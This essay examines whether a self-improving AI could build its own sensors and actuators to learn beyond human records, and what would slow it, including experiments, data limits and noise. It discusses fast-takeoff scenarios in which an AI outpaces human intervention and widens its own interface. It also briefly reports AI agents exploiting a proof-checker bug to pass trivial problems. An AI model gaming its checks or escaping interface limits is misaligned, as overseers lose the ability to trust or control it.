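# Whether a self-improving AI could build its own sensors and tools, and what would limit how fast it learns

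## The claim, its premises and the terms needed

Present-day AI systems get most of what they know about the world from records that people made, such as books, web pages, computer code, photographs and tables of measurements. Some people conclude that a system trained on these records can know no more than they contain or imply. This claim is the human-knowledge bound. The usual reply is that an AI could collect facts nobody had ever written down if it could make new instruments for observing the world and new means of acting on it. Critics of this reply point out that instruments can mislead, that experiments take time, and that every laboratory depends on factories, electricity and people. Forecasts of how suddenly an AI could gain power depend partly on who is right.

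Four comments on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI risk, cover much of the dispute. The thread was about what computing power alone, meaning processor speed and memory, could do for an AI. One commenter said that a limit under discussion need not apply to something that can "generate its own sensors and effectors", meaning its own ways of observing the world and acting on it. Another answered that this changed the subject, since building physical things is different from adding computation. The reply was that sensors and effectors are an AI's inputs and outputs and need not be physical. On this view, the terms date from a time when people expected AI mainly to run robots, but a web crawler can be a sensor, and an edit to Wikipedia can be an effect on the world. The last comment accepted this but still objected that crawling the web very fast will not give anyone a breakthrough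 in building nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules).

Both commenters are partly right. A program can open a new data feed in seconds, and the feed may carry readings that no person has looked at. But the feed still comes from an instrument that somebody installed. If no instrument detects the thing in question, somebody or something has to build one.

### Sensors, actuators, observables and tools

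A sensor is anything that turns a state of the world into a reading that a system can use, such as a kitchen thermometer or the online feed that supplies a phone's weather report. An actuator, or effector, is anything through which a system changes the world, such as the motor that opens a garage door or the network message that starts the motor.

*Interface-bound agents #2*, a post that the blogger billjackson7 calls exploratory and probably wrong on some mathematical points, describes an agent as a series of connected parts. Sensors convert physical quantities into signals, and an input channel carries the signals to a processor at a rate of R_in bits per second. The processor can be arbitrarily powerful. An output channel carries its decisions to the actuators at a second rate, R_out. It follows that at most R_in × t bits about the world can arrive in t seconds, however fast the processor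 is. A new sensor can help by bringing in more bits, as a hundred extra thermometers would, or by bringing in bits about something the old sensors did not register.

An observable is a property of the world that some available sensor can register, so what counts as observable depends on equipment as well as on nature. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no smell, so its level in a bedroom is an observable only for a household with an alarm.

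A tool is a program or device that a system makes or adopts to do a task it could otherwise do only slowly or not at all. Spreadsheets and spanners are both tools, and some tools, such as microscopes, are also sensors. The writer Venkatesh Rao observes in *Can Robots Yearn For Phantom Limbs?* that tools differ a good deal in range. A spanner helps only where there are nuts of the right size, while a hand's ability to twist and turn helps almost anywhere. This difference matters for an AI that has to equip itself, because with something as versatile as a hand it could make many special-purpose tools, but a collection of special-purpose tools may not be enough to make a hand.

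A self-improving learning system is an AI system that uses what it learns to improve its own methods, equipment or successors. A coding assistant fits this definition once its makers use it to write the software that trains the next version. The definition allows people to take part in the process, and how far the process could run without them is a separate question.

### The argument

With these terms the reply to the human-knowledge bound becomes an argument with four premises.

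1. Human records limit a system that learns only from them.
2. New sensors give access to facts outside those records.
3. An AI could design, build and calibrate such sensors.
4. It could do so fast enough, and with little enough outside help, to outpace people.

The first three premises are enough to conclude that an AI can exceed human knowledge, meaning that it can learn something no human record contained when it began. They do not require it to learn quickly or work independently. An AI that spent forty years on a single new detector, and relied on a hundred technicians to assemble it, would still satisfy them.

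The first premise is a concession to the sceptic. If it is false, and a system can get beyond human knowledge by thinking harder about existing records, the same conclusion follows more easily, without new sensors. The size of the concession depends on what "imply" means in the human-knowledge bound. Rao, in *A Camera, Not an Engine*, compares AI to a camera pointed at data, and holds that its output depends far more on the data than on the processing. His example is the Webb space telescope, which registers real infrared light, with false colour added in processing so that people can see the result. The comparison supports the first two premises together, because the novelty came from a sensor for light that eyes do not register. But Rao also says that very large piles of data contain "worlds within worlds" that nobody suspected, since no person can hold so much data in mind. If he is right,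 existing records imply a good deal that no human knows, and the bound is higher than the sceptic's wording suggests.

The opposite mistake is to suppose that a clever enough system hardly needs data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who reports having done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, objects to talk of superintelligences (AI systems far beyond human ability) that draw impossible inferences from virtually no input. It also objects to people who dismiss neural networks because they need so much more data than a human does, and argues that both camps misunderstand how learning works. If the essay is right about superintelligences, the second and third premises matter, because an AI could not make up for a missing observation by reasoning faster.

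Few people would dispute the second premise, given the history of telescopes and microscopes. The third is harder, and it combines several tasks that can succeed or fail separately. A program might design a device that no workshop can make, or a workshop might make a device whose readings nobody can interpret. To calibrate a sensor is to establish how its readings correspond to the world, and with what error. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is still useful to someone who knows about the error, but it misleads everyone else. The third premise also assumes that the system can make sense of the data from a working sensor. This assumption conflicts with the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new basic concepts from raw data.

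### What the alarming conclusion adds

People who worry about a sudden gain in AI power want to conclude that an AI could pull so far ahead of people, and so quickly, that people could not catch up or intervene. This conclusion is stronger than "an AI can learn something new", and it requires the fourth premise, which contains two conditions.

Neither fast discovery nor independence from people would by itself give an AI a decisive lead, though an AI with either could still be dangerous. If an AI makes discoveries very fast but every instrument it uses is in a laboratory that people own and staff, the staff can read the same instruments and switch them off. If it runs its own workshops without human help but needs decades for each discovery, people have decades to notice and to learn the same things themselves. The pace it has to beat will also rise, because people will have AI tools of their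 own.

Alarming scenarios sometimes take this premise for granted. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, quotes an example from a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. Engineers train an AI to value smiling human faces. Later the AI becomes superhumanly intelligent, "has built its own nanotech infrastructure", and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Loosemore attacks the story's account of motivation: he finds it incoherent that so intelligent a system would misread its purpose so badly. But the story also leaves out how the AI learned enough about matter at the nanoscale to build the infrastructure, which instruments it used, and how many attempts failed. Those questions are separate from the question of the AI's motivation.

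### The loop

The third and fourth premises describe a process that has to repeat, since one new sensor seldom settles much. Each turn has six steps:

1. choose a question
2. design a sensor or tool
3. build it
4. calibrate it
5. run experiments
6. update

In an invented example, an AI has to find out whether tomato plants with a fungal infection give off a certain gas days before their leaves show damage. It designs a detector for the gas, and a workshop builds it. Calibration means exposing the detector to air with known amounts of the gas and comparing its readings with those amounts. If the readings drift, the AI goes back to the design step. In the experiments, the detector records the gas level around infected and healthy plants. The AI then revises its beliefs about the plants. If it is self-improving, it may also revise how it designs detectors so that the next cycle goes better.

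Faster thinking shortens some of these steps much more than others. It helps with the choice of question, the design and the update. It may also help with the experiments if it leads to a plan that needs fewer plants. But an infection still takes days to develop, and the workshop still needs materials. If the new sensor is only a software feed, building it may take almost no time, but a person or a machine must still find out what the feed's numbers mean.

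To start the loop, an AI also needs an existing actuator it can use to build its first new sensor, even if that is only the ability to send an order to a supplier. What it can make next depends on what it already controls or can persuade others to do.

### Sandberg's list of limits

The idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate predates this worry about instruments. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument includes only design steps, with no laboratory work or waiting for results.

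In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked the readers of an email list what would most limit the speed of such a process. He had come from a workshop on intelligence explosions, where he was struck by how confident some participants were about the speed. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, reproduces his seven candidates:

1. the rate of economic growth
2. the availability of investment
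3. the gathering of empirical information, by experiment or by interaction with an environment
4. the complexity of software
5. demand for hardware against the hardware available
6. bandwidth, the rate at which data can move
7. delays due to the speed of light

Sandberg added that it would be easy to suggest more, and asked which of them limit the process most and how anyone could find out. The third item covers most of the loop. The first, second and fifth affect whether anyone can pay for the loop and equip it. Software complexity affects how well the system can design its next tool or version, and the last two items concern how fast information travels within and between machines.

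Loosemore thinks that none of the seven, including slow experiments, is likely to prevent an explosion once an AI can understand its own design. He defines an explosion as a rise from human level to something 100 or 1,000 times as great. He suggests that at the upper figure, AI scientists could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, if the whole gain were in speed of thought. The example suits his purpose because a theorist can do much of this work using existing results. But the best-known early test of Einstein's general theory used photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse, and faster thinking could not have made the eclipse happen sooner. Loosemore also makes the larger claim that a thousand years of new science and technology might arrive in one year, but only on the condition, given in brackets, that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.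 People who doubt the fourth premise question whether that condition would hold.

### Why the speed matters for catastrophic risk

If an AI learned something dangerous about viruses or power grids at the pace of ordinary science, governments and other laboratories would have time to learn it too and prepare, but they might not if the AI learned it in a week with instruments nobody else had. According to Sandberg, self-improvement that is fast compared with the time societies need to adapt could leave a single winner, while slower growth would let several superintelligent systems emerge. In Loosemore's example, an AI that needs five years to double its intelligence leaves governments and companies some time to adjust, while one that needs two months leaves them very little. An AI that can make its own sensors and actuators can also widen its own interface, which weakens one possible safeguard.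 billjackson7 explores the idea that a narrow interface limits the harm an AI can do, however powerful its processing. That limit lasts only while somebody else controls what the AI may build or connect to.

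## How far human knowledge limits a system trained on it

People who say that human knowledge limits a system trained on it may mean any of three things. The first is that humanity has written too little text for AI systems to keep improving. The second is that a system that learns by imitation has nothing to copy that is better than the best human work. The third and most ambitious claim is that such a system cannot form concepts that people lack. An AI could get past one of these limits and still be held back by another.

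### Too little text

Language models learn by predicting text, and they have improved partly because developers trained them on more of it. The point at which suitable text runs out is called the data wall. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates when developers will reach it. The paper counts text in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. One token is about 0.8 English words.

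Villalobos and colleagues estimate the size of the searchable web by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by the plain text on an average page (about 7,000 bytes) and dividing by the bytes in a token (about four). Their median estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion tokens. They think only 10 to 40 per cent of this is good enough to use after duplicates are removed. But a model can usefully train on the same text several times, which they count as multiplying the supply by up to five. They put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

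The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years. The full forecast has a median of 2028, with an 80 per cent probability that the date falls between 2026 and 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

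In 2022, the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated books and papers, and that training on the same text repeatedly does little harm. Most of the delay therefore came from better use of existing text, which is a reason to treat the 2028 figure as uncertain too.

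A shortage of text limits how far one method of training can grow, but not what a system can work out from the text it has. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to find ways around the shortage, such as training on text written by AI and on other kinds of data. They left astronomical and other scientific data, the kind new sensors would mostly produce, out of their estimate because nobody had shown that it helps to train language models.

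In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also think the data wall may only slow progress. They acknowledge evidence that a model gets worse when it is repeatedly retrained on its own raw output. But if the model first uses extra computation to improve its answers, those answers may be worth learning from.

### Nothing better to imitate

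More training text of a given standard will not help a system much if it has to exceed that standard. The research organisation Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for roughly the best training data that a company can easily get from human experts or from things they have built. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the examples of an expert recording, step by step, how best to design a machine-learning experiment, and an exercise in which an AI has to rebuild a complex program that people wrote. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration would be below the ceiling.

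So far developers have improved their data mainly by bringing it closer to this level, filtering out bad web pages and paying specialists to produce examples. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. No person can supply examples above this level, so an AI would have to produce better ones than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. This takes scarce computing power.

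Forethought expects the limits of human knowledge to slow progress without stopping it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts can already build exercises that take an AI beyond their own level. Forethought adds that training data in many fields has been close to those limits for some time. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

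Another obstacle, the paradigm tax, arises once an AI has invented something. Current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as the original paper. If an AI devised a replacement, none of that material would exist for it. Developers could add the AI's write-up to the next model's training data, but today's models need many varied examples to learn an idea. Someone would have to generate those examples or find a training method that needs fewer. Forethought thinks that both are feasible, and that neither the ceiling nor the tax would stop progress from accelerating.

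The paradigm tax is weak support for the claim that human knowledge limits what an AI can learn, because it applies only after an AI has found something that was in no human record. It makes new knowledge harder to use, which affects how fast the AI learns.

### No concepts beyond human ones

A deeper limit would be the abstraction barrier, an inability to go beyond concepts that people have already put into symbols. According to Genewein and colleagues, current models are very good at absorbing and recombining such concepts, but whether they can go beyond them is an open question. If they cannot, their superhuman results come only from superhuman speed and memory.

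Genewein and colleagues consider a hypothetical model trained on as many tokens as a modern one, but only on the science of pre-industrial, pre-Newtonian times. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the outcome, but the imagined model lacks both concepts and observations, and the example doesn't separate the two. Physicists arrived at quantum mechanics partly by trying to explain the precise colours of light that heated gases give off, which nobody had measured before Newton. Newton's law of gravitation would be a cleaner test. Johannes Kepler had published his laws of planetary motion by 1619, so a pre-Newtonian library already held much of the evidence for universal gravitation, without the concept.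 A model that failed to find the law in that library would be much better evidence for the barrier than one that failed to find quantum mechanics.

The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the report, who argues that computation cannot discover new basic concepts unless an experiencing agent first connects physical reality to symbols. If "experiencing" means conscious, a system with excellent sensors might still not meet his condition. The report's practical conclusion is less demanding: AI may have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the world, so its progress would depend on the speed of experiments. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier holds for each system, large groups of systems might still go far beyond human ability.

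### Learning from the rules of a game

Board games are the clearest case of a program surpassing the best human examples. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with the rules of Go and random moves, and after three days of playing against itself it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

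The method starts with a neural network that takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays a complete game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the search's choices and its predictions move closer to the actual result. The cycle repeats with the better network, which improves the next round of searching.

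This cycle does not depend on human examples, so the human-quality ceiling does not apply. The data wall does not apply either, because the program makes more data by playing more games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

AlphaZero doesn't test the abstraction barrier hypothesis, which is about systems trained on human concepts, because it started with little more than the rules. Its task was also unusually easy in one respect, since a program that knows the rules of Go can simulate the game perfectly, at any speed, and always find out who won.

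### Mathematics in 2026

A computer can also check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, by testing whether each step follows from the ones before. DeepMind's AlphaProof program used this kind of feedback. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more using a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

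By 2026 AI systems had moved on to research problems. Genewein and colleagues list FrontierMath, which covers advanced mathematics, among the tests on which models are quickly approaching human-level performance. But the people who write such a test already know the answers. A high score can show that a model has caught up with experts, but it is little evidence of whether the model can find something new.

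Open problems are a better test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, which was to be the company's next major model, each with a formal proof in Lean. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that they cover 372 groups of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

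OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

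A Lean proof shows only that a formal conclusion follows from formal assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the formal version matches the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two separate proofs.

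The checker can also be faulty. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick.

Checking that a result is correct also doesn't show whether it is new, and the claim that human knowledge limits a system is about whether it can produce new results. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Experts quoted by Scientific American said that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers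 without proper citation. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that the company denies this.

The human-quality ceiling could hold in formal mathematics only if nearly every machine-checked result misstated its problem or repeated published work. Even allowing generously for such problems, it would be surprising if none of the results were both correct and new. There is much less evidence about the abstraction barrier, because a checker will accept a new, correct proof whether it uses only known concepts or introduces a new idea.

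A defender of the bound could reply that the human record contains the usual axioms of mathematics, so it already implied every theorem proved from them. This reading of "imply" is broad enough to keep the 2026 results within the bound, but it also means the bound no longer rules out learning things that no person knows.

A system learning Go or formal mathematics needs no new sensor, because an ordinary computer can check whether a game is won or a proof follows from its axioms. The system can try something, get a reliable result and try again without learning anything more about the physical world.

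### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want to extend this way of learning beyond games and proofs. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score called a reward. They argue that most of the human data that could still improve a strong system has been used or soon will be, and that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are by definition not in existing data. They conclude that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

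Developers often train a language model by having people judge its answers. Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert rates a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the system learns what experts expect to work and cannot discover a strategy that they undervalue. They propose using "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of an action. A system looking for a stronger material could use measurements of tensile strength, and a health assistant could use a person's resting heart rate and sleep. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than judging the recipe on paper.

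In Silver and Sutton's example, an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton therefore propose letting AI interact with the world. Genewein and colleagues use a similar pre-Newtonian example to ask whether AI can form new concepts at all.

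Their case is strongest in games and mathematics, where they can point to results. They concede that earlier reinforcement learning did not carry over from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended reality, but they predicted that newer systems soon would. They also assumed that those systems would have the instruments they need. Tensile strength, for example, can guide a search for materials only if the system has a machine that measures it.

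In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks they have nothing to practise on. He thinks the experience they need will be slow to collect. The internet is full of code, and producing code is most of what a programmer does, but for tasks like negotiating or raising money for a company, it mostly has descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess.

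Simulations and tests may not make up for the missing practice. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a coding test. If tests are that unreliable in programming, a system that uses tests of political or commercial skill to improve itself could be getting better only at the tests. He adds that for some tasks the information does not exist yet, such as how millions of customers will respond to a product they have not had the chance to buy. He concludes that broad superintelligence will not arrive until companies use AI throughout the economy.

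Forethought takes the opposing view that AI researchers working inside a data centre might invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A system using it could learn most jobs from a few months of messy data. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method that produced it works for both games, so a method developed on virtual tasks could plausibly work on real ones. Reed doubts that anyone could recognise the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. He also points out that even a far more efficient learner gains nothing if the relevant data does not exist.

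That last point is sound, and Forethought's plan allows for it by including a period of data collection. The disagreement is about how much contact with the world a system needs and how long that contact takes. Reed's market argument is convincing for products and politics, where success depends on what other people choose, but less so for his example of curing Alzheimer's disease. An AI would not have to run shops and schools before finding a cure, though it would need laboratories, patients and years of trials.

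### Where the bound still holds

In board games and formal mathematics, the best human examples no longer set the limit. That limit applies only partly in programming, because a computer can run code and report the result, but the SWE-Bench figures suggest that automatic tests miss much of what makes code good. The limit still applies in work such as strategic advice, where the only feedback is an expert's opinion of the answer. A system can produce such work faster than people do, and perhaps more consistently, but it cannot find out when the experts are wrong.

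In the natural sciences, human knowledge only partly limits what an AI can learn. An AI could find unnoticed patterns in existing records without new equipment. But if nobody has measured how much of a certain gas an infected tomato plant gives off on the second day of infection, the AI cannot work out the figure from those records. Theory may narrow the range, but finding the actual amount requires a person or a machine to measure it.

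Researchers do not yet know whether the abstraction barrier exists in any of these subjects. To test for it, they would need to see what a system trained on human concepts does with readings that those concepts do not explain.

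## What a set of sensors can teach, and what a new one adds

Information theory, the mathematics of signals that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, quantifies how much a set of measurements can reveal. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. Counting bits helps distinguish what an AI could learn by thinking harder about its existing readings from what it could learn only with another sensor.

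### How much a reading can carry

Let W be something unknown, such as which fungus has infected a plant. Let Y₁ to Yₙ be n readings, and let C be the most information that any one reading can carry. Together, the readings can give at most n times C bits about W:

I(W; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ n × C

Each reading from a thermometer that can show 64 different values carries at most 6 bits, because six yes/no answers have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. A hundred readings carry at most 600 bits. In practice they carry far fewer, because anyone who has seen the first 99 temperatures can usually guess the hundredth.

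By the same counting, a method that always singles out the right one of a million hypotheses needs at least 20 yes/no results. Nineteen results can come out in 524,288 ways, which is too few to give every hypothesis its own pattern, while 20 can come out in 1,048,576 ways. A lucky guess can get there sooner, but guessing does not lower the average number needed. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that one more bit can, on average, remove at most half of the remaining probability.

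Errors raise the number of tests needed. If each test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it provides at most about 0.53 bits of information, and finding the right hypothesis reliably takes at least about 38 tests. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, unlike the automatic checks available in mathematics.

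### What further computation can add

Processing sensor readings cannot add information about W. If Z is calculated from the readings Y and no other evidence about W, then I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; Y), because Z depends on W only through Y. This is called the data-processing inequality. For example, if two different number plates would produce exactly the same blurred photograph, no software can tell from the photograph which plate was there. Software with information about which plates exist may guess better, but that information came from other data.

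Computation can still be very useful, because readings often contain information that nobody can use until someone works it out. For example, the number 1,022,117 already determines its two prime factors, 1,009 and 1,013, but most people would need a calculator and some time to find them.

Yudkowsky compares two ways to predict coin tosses in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he co-founded. Laplace's rule, a formula for predicting the next toss, uses only the numbers of heads and tails so far. If a coin lands heads, tails, tails over and over, its estimate of the chance of heads approaches one in three. A person who spots the pattern can predict nearly every toss from the same record.

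Some sensor readings also contain information that the sensor's makers never meant it to pick up. billjackson7 mentions an AI that recovers sound from the vibrations visible in a video. The improvement comes from better processing, since the camera is unchanged. Control engineers use a related method called a state estimator, a program that predicts what the sensors should read and corrects its picture of the world when the actual readings differ. A good estimator can track things that no sensor measures directly, much as a driver with a broken fuel gauge can estimate the remaining fuel from the distance driven since the last fill-up.

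The data-processing inequality limits how much an AI can learn from existing readings, but nobody knows how close human science is to that limit.

### What a better sensor saves

Suppose an AI wants to know whether infected tomato plants give off more gas than healthy ones. The true difference between the averages is 0.1 units, and single readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level), and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does (the power). With one reading per plant, the number of plants needed in each group is

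n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation, d is the difference, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The answer is about 1,570 plants per group. Because the noise enters as a square, a standard deviation a tenth as large cuts the number a hundredfold, to about 16.

A new detector achieves this only if the noise came from the old detector. If healthy plants differ in how much gas they give off, even a perfect detector will record those differences. When both contribute, their squares add up to the square of the total, so detector noise of 0.8 and plant-to-plant variation of 0.6 also give a total of 1.

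| Source of the scatter | Plants per group, old detector | Plants per group, detector with a tenth of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| All from the detector | 1,570 | 16 |
| Detector 0.8, plants 0.6 | 1,570 | 575 |
| All from the plants | 1,570 | 1,570 |

In the last two cases, a cleverer plan would help more than an even better detector. The AI could compare measurements of each plant from before and after infection, which would remove any steady differences between plants.

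A new sensor can reduce noise or take more readings per second. If the old detector's errors are random and independent, averaging 100 readings of each plant cuts the detector noise to a tenth, just as the better detector would. But averaging cannot remove a constant error, and extra readings of something already well known add little. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, asks what frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds to the first 2,000, and adds that a 400-megapixel camera gives hardly more information than a toy one if both are in a dark room with the lens cap on.

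A third gain is a new observable. If a sensor's readings have no connection with W, they carry zero bits about it, however many are taken. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) gives the example of the LIGO detector, which first registered gravitational waves in 2015 by measuring changes in distance of a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. No earlier instrument was sensitive enough. In a case like this, a large enough reduction in noise amounts to a new observable.

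### Why actuators matter

Suppose the AI watches a greenhouse through its gas detector and a camera. Half the plants give off the gas, and 80 per cent of those later develop damaged leaves, compared with 10 per cent of the other plants. The gas may be poisoning the leaves, or the fungus may cause both the gas and the damage while the gas does no harm. Both explanations fit the record equally well, so watching ten thousand more plants would make the two percentages more exact but would not show which explanation is right.

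With a valve and a fan, the AI could test whether the gas or the fungus damages the leaves. It would surround a randomly chosen half of the plants with the gas and blow the gas away from the rest. If the gas is the cause, 80 per cent of the gassed plants and 10 per cent of the ventilated ones will develop damaged leaves. If the fungus is the cause, about 45 per cent of each group will, because the random choice gives both groups the same share of infected plants.

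In the notation of causal inference, P(damage | gas) is the rate of damage among plants that happen to have gas around them, and P(damage | do(gas)) is the rate when somebody puts the gas there. Passive data give the first rate directly, but getting the second from the same data requires assumptions about what causes what.

Sometimes those assumptions are reasonable. If the greenhouse fan fails in one corner for reasons unrelated to the plants, the AI gets something close to the experiment without having to run it. Economists and epidemiologists often rely on such natural experiments where, as Krauss notes, controlled ones are not feasible, but they have to wait for a suitable accident.

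Actuators also help to keep out unwanted influences. By titotal's estimate, two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each about ten billion times as hard, so watching apples will not reveal the attraction. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls by placing large ones of about 160 kilograms each next to small ones on a delicate balance and shutting out draughts.

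### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks people who expect an overnight leap in technology forget how much depends on work of this kind. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he calls the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories and within days has molecules that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Kelly expects little to happen the day after such an AI appears.

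He argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because too much of the necessary data is missing. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. His separate objection is that experiments on living things take time.

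Kelly is right about facts that only a collider can register, but "nothing new" is too strong, since a smarter physicist might find something in the recordings that colliders have already made. Part of the scenario he mocked has also come closer. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them, without needing a new instrument. But it had learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes people had measured over several decades, so it also supports Kelly's view that thinking needs data.

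*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often fail to see what they could already do. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. An AI might find many more inventions like the balloon, which people could have made earlier if they had thought of it. But the balloon is a less helpful example for Kelly's case of ageing cells, where he believes the facts themselves are missing.

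*Think Twice* also argues that some conclusions need surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to describe. But by the counting above, 20 bits are enough to pick out one face in a million, so 168 is plenty. The participants had also seen Napoleon before, so they only had to pick out a face they already knew.

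The reply concedes that experiments are necessary, for example to find out how metabolism works or what lies under the surface of the Moon. It disagrees with Kelly mainly about how many experiments an AI would need. It suggests that with better sensors, an experiment on ten cells might replace one that now needs a million. That is possible only if most of the noise comes from the instruments and not from differences among the cells, which vary just as tomato plants do.

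### The webcam and the apple

*That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that learning needs very little data. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 by present standards, and stars begin to brighten and dim in sequence, sending one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have some 4.2 million bits, which form a grid like a picture. After years of analysis, their two leading theories are that the grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it may encode a cellular automaton, a program that updates a grid by fixed rules.

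Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional space but none of the leading automaton theories. The third grid leads to a large correction, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. People eventually find that the senders are rather stupid, and come to understand them well enough to manipulate them.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be actively considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

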